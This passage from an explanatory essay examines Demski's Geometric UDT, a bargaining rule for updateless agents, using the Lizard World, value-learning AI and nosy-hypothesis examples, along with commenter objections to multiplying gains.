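The proposal is most attractive as a defence against strange worlds in a broad prior. Suppose the agent gives even odds to Earth and to Lizard World, where lizards will pay it $100 for every dollar it would burn on Earth. Under this prior, an ordinary UDT agent has an expected gain of $49.50 for each dollar it burns on Earth, so it burns all its money there. A Geometric UDT agent burns nothing, because each dollar burned is a loss under the Earth hypothesis and nothing in Lizard World makes up for it.

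The same reasoning leads the agent to refuse to pay Omega. Once the agent has seen tails, heads is also a world that would benefit from the payment and give nothing back. The agent can ignore the lizards and still pay Omega only if the prior is divided so that Lizard World is in one hypothesis and both outcomes of Earth's coin flip are in another.

Even then, the lizards keep some influence. Paying Omega gains $4,950 under the Earth hypothesis but nothing under the lizard hypothesis, so the product of the gains is zero. If the agent also burns d dollars, the product is (4,950 − d) × 100d, which is largest when d is $2,475. The agent therefore pays Omega and burns half of what it expects to gain, even though Lizard World contributed nothing, because the rule treats any improvement on the no-deal policy as a joint gain to share. The second formula is much better here because if Lizard World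 has a probability of one in a million, it gets only about half a cent of the $4,950.

Neither formula helps against the lizards that Demski first described, who reward an agent for behaving updatefully. The no-deal policy is already updateful, so under the lizard hypothesis the agent gets the whole reward without a deal and would forfeit it by paying Omega on Earth. The bargain excludes paying because of that loss, even if the probability of Lizard World is only one in a billion. An ordinary UDT agent can at least disregard the lizards if they are unlikely enough relative to the size of their reward.

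In 2024, Demski asked whether bargaining could justify mostly ignoring Lizard World because its demands are too greedy. It can if the lizards want something an updateful agent wouldn't do, but if they want what the agent would do anyway, bargaining gives them a veto. By the same logic, Alice would swerve whenever a predictor dared, however unlikely she thought he was to be the crazy type, because if he is, always daring gives her a payoff 9 lower than swerving.

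### An AI that must learn what people value

Demski's main reason for the proposal is an apparent conflict in the design of a superintelligent AI. Someone might think that the AI should follow UDT, since otherwise it would rewrite itself, and that it has to learn what people value, because human values are too complicated to write down. But learning seems to require updating on evidence, and a UDT agent never updates.

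Often the hypotheses do not conflict. In the choice between rainbows and puppies that Demski discussed with Slepnev, a UDT agent finds out which is right to make and makes it, as long as each hypothesis counts only what happens in its own world.

The trouble comes from nosy neighbours, which also value what happens in one another's worlds. A utility function scores only one world at a time, but it can still give weight to other worlds because a world can contain facts about them. Someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and a utility function could count the puppies in the simulation. Mathematics alone may be enough, since somewhere it contains a good description of both worlds. The Game of Life is a simple mathematical system that evolves on a grid, and a person who cares about its patterns whether or not anyone ever runs it already has values of this kind.

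Beliefs can have the same effect without such values. In one of Demski's examples, Omega lives in puppy-world, simulates rainbow-world, and creates or destroys puppies according to what the AI does in the simulation. Utility under the puppy hypothesis then depends on the AI's behaviour in rainbow-world, even though it counts only real puppies.

Suppose both hypotheses value the other world's contents as much as their own, and that a universe of rainbows is again worth 100 and a universe of puppies 90. The four policies then score as follows.

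| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A UDT agent therefore always makes rainbows, whatever it learns about people.

Demski rejects giving such hypotheses a probability of zero, because human values may be like that. For example, most people who condemn torture would also condemn it in a world whose inhabitants approved of it.

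Under Geometric UDT, the no-deal policy is to make what people value, which scores 100 and 90 under the two hypotheses. Always making rainbows gains 100 under one hypothesis and loses 90 under the other, so the product is −9,000 and the AI rejects that policy. This is the protection Demski wanted. But under the formula, making what people *don't* value ties with making what they do, because both have a product of zero. The designers would have to add a rule that breaks ties in favor of the no-deal policy.

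When a trade is possible, the result can be stranger. With different numbers, each world could be better suited to the other's product. Say rainbow-world can yield rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 180, and puppy-world can yield puppies worth 90 or rainbows worth 200. If the AI makes puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world, the rainbow hypothesis scores 200 instead of 100 and the puppy hypothesis scores 180 instead of 90, so the AI accepts this bargain. In puppy-world, people who value puppies then watch it fill their universe with rainbows, and their compensation is puppies in a universe that doesn't exist. The guarantee that no hypothesis does worse holds only if we count those puppies at full value, as the hypothesis's score does.

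The AI may instead be uncertain which of two candidates is the right human prior, as in Demski's earlier example. If the candidates are the parties to the bargain, the right one does at least as well as it would have if the AI had learned which was right and used it. Demski thinks uncertainty about values reduces to uncertainty about the prior, because one can treat "people value puppies" as a fact that might be true of the world. He adds that under UDT, a probability starts to look like a measure of how much the agent cares about a branch.

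### Whether the rainbows were a mistake

One commenter thought the UDT agent was right to make rainbows. The commenter reasoned that if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds are the best description of what people want. But he said that if the odds express uncertainty about values that people really have and can't yet articulate, people would want the AI to serve those values, and the bargain comes close to doing that.

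The commenter asked whether this still held if both hypotheses were nosy. Demski answered that we know the bargain is better by our true values, whatever they are. That is false in the table, where always making rainbows scores 200 and the bargain scores 100 if people value rainbows. The bargain is never worse than the *updateful* policy, but that is a weaker claim. The bargain also avoids the outcome in which people value puppies and get none, so someone who cares more about avoiding that than about the average has a reason to prefer it. In an earlier draft appended to his reply, Demski conceded that tying the AI's values to ours seems worthwhile only if we assume the hypotheses aren't nosy.

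Another commenter suggested giving the AI the goal of making its own acts fit the values it observes, rather than maximising those values across all worlds. This removes the problem from the example, but only by giving the AI values that may be less nosy than those of the people it serves.

### When two hypotheses want opposite things

*Geometric UDT* acknowledges a fault in multiplying gains. Suppose two hypotheses are exactly opposed, so that whatever is good by one is bad by the other. Now suppose a policy gains 100 under each of two further hypotheses and leaves the opposed pair unaffected. The product is 100 × 100 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for no deal, so the formula gives the agent no reason to choose the policy, even though it is worse under none of the hypotheses.

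A commenter asked whether one pair of conflicting hypotheses spoils the whole bargain, even though ignoring the pair would benefit some hypotheses and harm none. Demski replied that it does, unless he had made an error. A change that doesn't affect the pair leaves their gains at zero, and a change that does affect them must hurt one of them. He expects that someone can improve the formula.

The fault is more common than the exchange suggests. The nosy rainbow and puppy hypotheses are an opposed pair, since with the original numbers one loses 90 for every 100 the other gains. Even a single hypothesis that no deal could benefit holds the product of gains at zero, which is presumably why Nash set such cases aside. An obvious repair is to exclude policies that harm any hypothesis, then multiply the gains of only the hypotheses that can gain.

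This repair fails if the set of hypotheses is so broad that every utility function in it has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning methods. Every change from the no-deal policy is then a loss under some hypothesis, so the agent keeps that policy and is simply updateful. Demski suggests requiring only that the policy be a good bargain for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values. He doesn't say how to choose the coalition. Choosing it means deciding beforehand which hypotheses the agent may ignore, which is much the same judgement as deciding how much weight Lizard World should have in the prior.
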